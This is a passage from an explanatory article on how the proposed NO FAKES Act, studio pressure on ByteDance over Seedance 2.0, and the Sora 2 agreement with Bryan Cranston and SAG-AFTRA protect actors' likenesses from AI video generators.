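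### Faces that only happen to match

The bill might not protect some actors who are not famous. The committee added a limit on liability for a "purely coincidental" resemblance to someone who has not achieved public recognition or whose likeness has no commercial value.

Suppose a model generates a waiter who looks exactly like an actor with a dozen small television roles. Her friends recognise the face, but the public does not. The producer could argue that the resemblance was a coincidence, and it would not matter that she earned her living from that face. She could reply that a model trained on her performances did not produce her face by chance. To prove this, she would need to know what was in the training data, which AI companies seldom disclose.

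In return for the federal right, the bill would override performers' state-law claims over digital replicas in films and other expressive works. It would exempt claims over sexual or election-related replicas and claims that state law already recognized on 2 January 2025, so the 2024 laws in Tennessee and California would survive. The bill would probably block a state from going further and making general-purpose toolmakers liable for replicas in films.

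### The free-speech objections

Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, argues that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship" without targeting the real privacy harms of replicas. In *Tell Congress* (2026), Trendacosta urged readers to oppose the bill before the committee voted.

The incentives give her good reason to worry about censorship. A website could owe up to $750,000 for wrongly leaving a replica up if a court finds it made no good-faith effort to comply, but it would usually owe nothing for wrongly removing a parody. Few moderators know whether a joke about Tom Cruise qualifies as satire, so deleting it is financially safer.

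Earlier versions of the bill gave users no formal way to contest a removal, and open-internet groups objected, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The 2026 version adds a counter-notice modelled on the one in American copyright law, but it is in some respects much harder to use. The uploader has to sign on paper in front of a notary, give an address and phone number, explain which exception applies and accept the jurisdiction of an American court.

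Even then, the website does not have to restore the clip. If it chooses to, it must wait at least 14 days after receiving the counter-notice and take reasonable steps to send a copy to the person who complained. An anonymous satirist who wanted her clip back would therefore risk telling the powerful man she had mocked where to find her. A joke about that week's news would also be out of date by the time the clip returned.

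One provision would limit a website's liability to actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believed that a clip was not a digital replica. But a parody with a realistic copy of Cruise's face is still a digital replica, even if it is lawful, so a website that kept a clip up because it reasonably but wrongly believed it was parody would not get that protection. Extending the provision to reasonable beliefs about satire would address much of Trendacosta's concern with little loss to actors.

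Supporters reply that the bill already exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, as well as historical and biographical works that do not mislead viewers about the person's participation. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or sends one without considering the exemptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, said the sponsors had strengthened the protections "without compromising Americans' free speech rights".

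The penalty should deter studios and agencies that send notices in bulk. But the victim of a false notice would have to sue to collect it, and a student whose parody was taken down probably won't sue. The exceptions work well for people who can afford to go to court, but the critics are right that most disputes over a clip will end long before that.

### One senator's objection

The bill's Senate sponsors are eight Republicans and eight Democrats, and the Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.

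Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, blocked the bill. He had voted for it in committee but now said it was not ready. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he asked whether the bill might cover satire from The Onion or the AI images that President Trump shares on social media. Blackburn insisted that it did not threaten free speech. Coons said the Senate had already held hearings and revised the text, and called the bill the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

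Cruz's examples are a fair test of the bill's wording, and the satire exception should cover The Onion. Trump's images are harder to classify, because some mock opponents and others could pass for real footage. But the dispute may not have been only about free speech. Raw Story described a long feud between the two senators over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and reported that negotiations had failed over a larger package that would have included the bill.

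By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it had passed in September, it would have applied only to later conduct and taken effect 180 days after enactment, so it would not have covered Robinson's original post.

### What the studios' letters achieved

Pressure produced results faster than Congress did. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance and Netflix each acted within days of the launch. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the first such letter the association had sent to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

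The letter accused ByteDance of having "reproduced and distributed content that blatantly infringes" the studios' copyrights (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2026). It thus accused ByteDance of infringing directly, not only of supplying a tool that other people misused. An actor with a publicity claim would want to make the same argument about the use of their face.

ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses. Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* places the promise shortly after the association's letter, but Fortune had reported it on 16 February, four days before the letter. The promise therefore followed the first complaints from individual studios and the public condemnations, including SAG-AFTRA's. The union may have had some influence on it, though the studios were the ones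 threatening to sue.

ByteDance later suspended Seedance 2.0's worldwide launch, according to Engadget, which cited earlier reports. On 17 March, Senators Blackburn and Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, calling the promised safeguards "a delay tactic" and demanding that he shut the model down (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). But ByteDance released a more advanced version, Seedance 2.5, in July.

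### An agreement about intellectual property

On 17 August the Motion Picture Association and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding. According to VideoAge International, it covers models such as Seedance and Seedream when offered through TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut, the AI app Dreamina and others. The two sides described it as a shared framework for keeping strong guardrails on these models "with the goal of protecting intellectual property", according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026).

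Intellectual property can include a person's likeness, and the NO FAKES Act would treat it that way. But ByteDance's promise in February mentioned intellectual property and likeness separately, which suggests the company considered them different. The goal stated in August mentions only intellectual property. Charles Rivkin, the association's chairman, was speaking for companies that own copyrights when he said the agreement reflected a belief that "copyright is a cornerstone of the film and television industry" (PetaPixel, *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, 2026).

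The public wording suggests a commitment to protect studio property but does not clearly promise actors anything. SAG-AFTRA is not one of the memorandum's two parties, so the union has no obvious way to enforce it. Rivkin also spoke of a "shared determination" to strengthen the guardrails further, which describes cooperation more than fixed duties.

Famous actors may still benefit by accident, because a filter that stops users from generating Ethan Hunt, Cruise's character in the *Mission: Impossible* films, has to recognise something very like Cruise. An actor who has never played a character the studios want to protect would get no help. The filter also wouldn't help Cruise if it looked for costumes, titles and character names and the user put him in a new role.

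A test reported in August found that Seedance 2.5 blocked prompts for Cruise and Pitt. That would be an improvement on February, but a company can easily block a short list of famous names. A stricter test would cover a few hundred working actors, misspelling some names, describing other actors without naming them, and uploading photographs of the rest. It would also repeat each attempt, because a generator can block a request once and allow it the next time.

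### The statement on Sora 2

Actors got a clearer promise from OpenAI in 2025. After the company launched its video generator Sora 2, users made clips with the face and voice of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, about three weeks after the launch, he, the union, OpenAI and Hollywood's talent agencies issued a joint statement.

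OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails. It reaffirmed that people had to opt in before Sora could use their voice or likeness, and promised to deal quickly with complaints. The statement also supported the NO FAKES Act. It set no payment or penalty, and OpenAI's retreat from video in 2026 has made the statement less useful in practice. But the union was a party to it, and it dealt directly with faces and voices, which the announcement of the August memorandum did not.

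OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. It is an American company that any actor could sue in the United States, and it wanted Hollywood's goodwill, as its deal with Disney two months later showed. ByteDance had less to gain from the actors, and the studios were the bigger threat to it. California's likeness statute sets minimum damages of $750, while American copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, and a large studio owns thousands of works.
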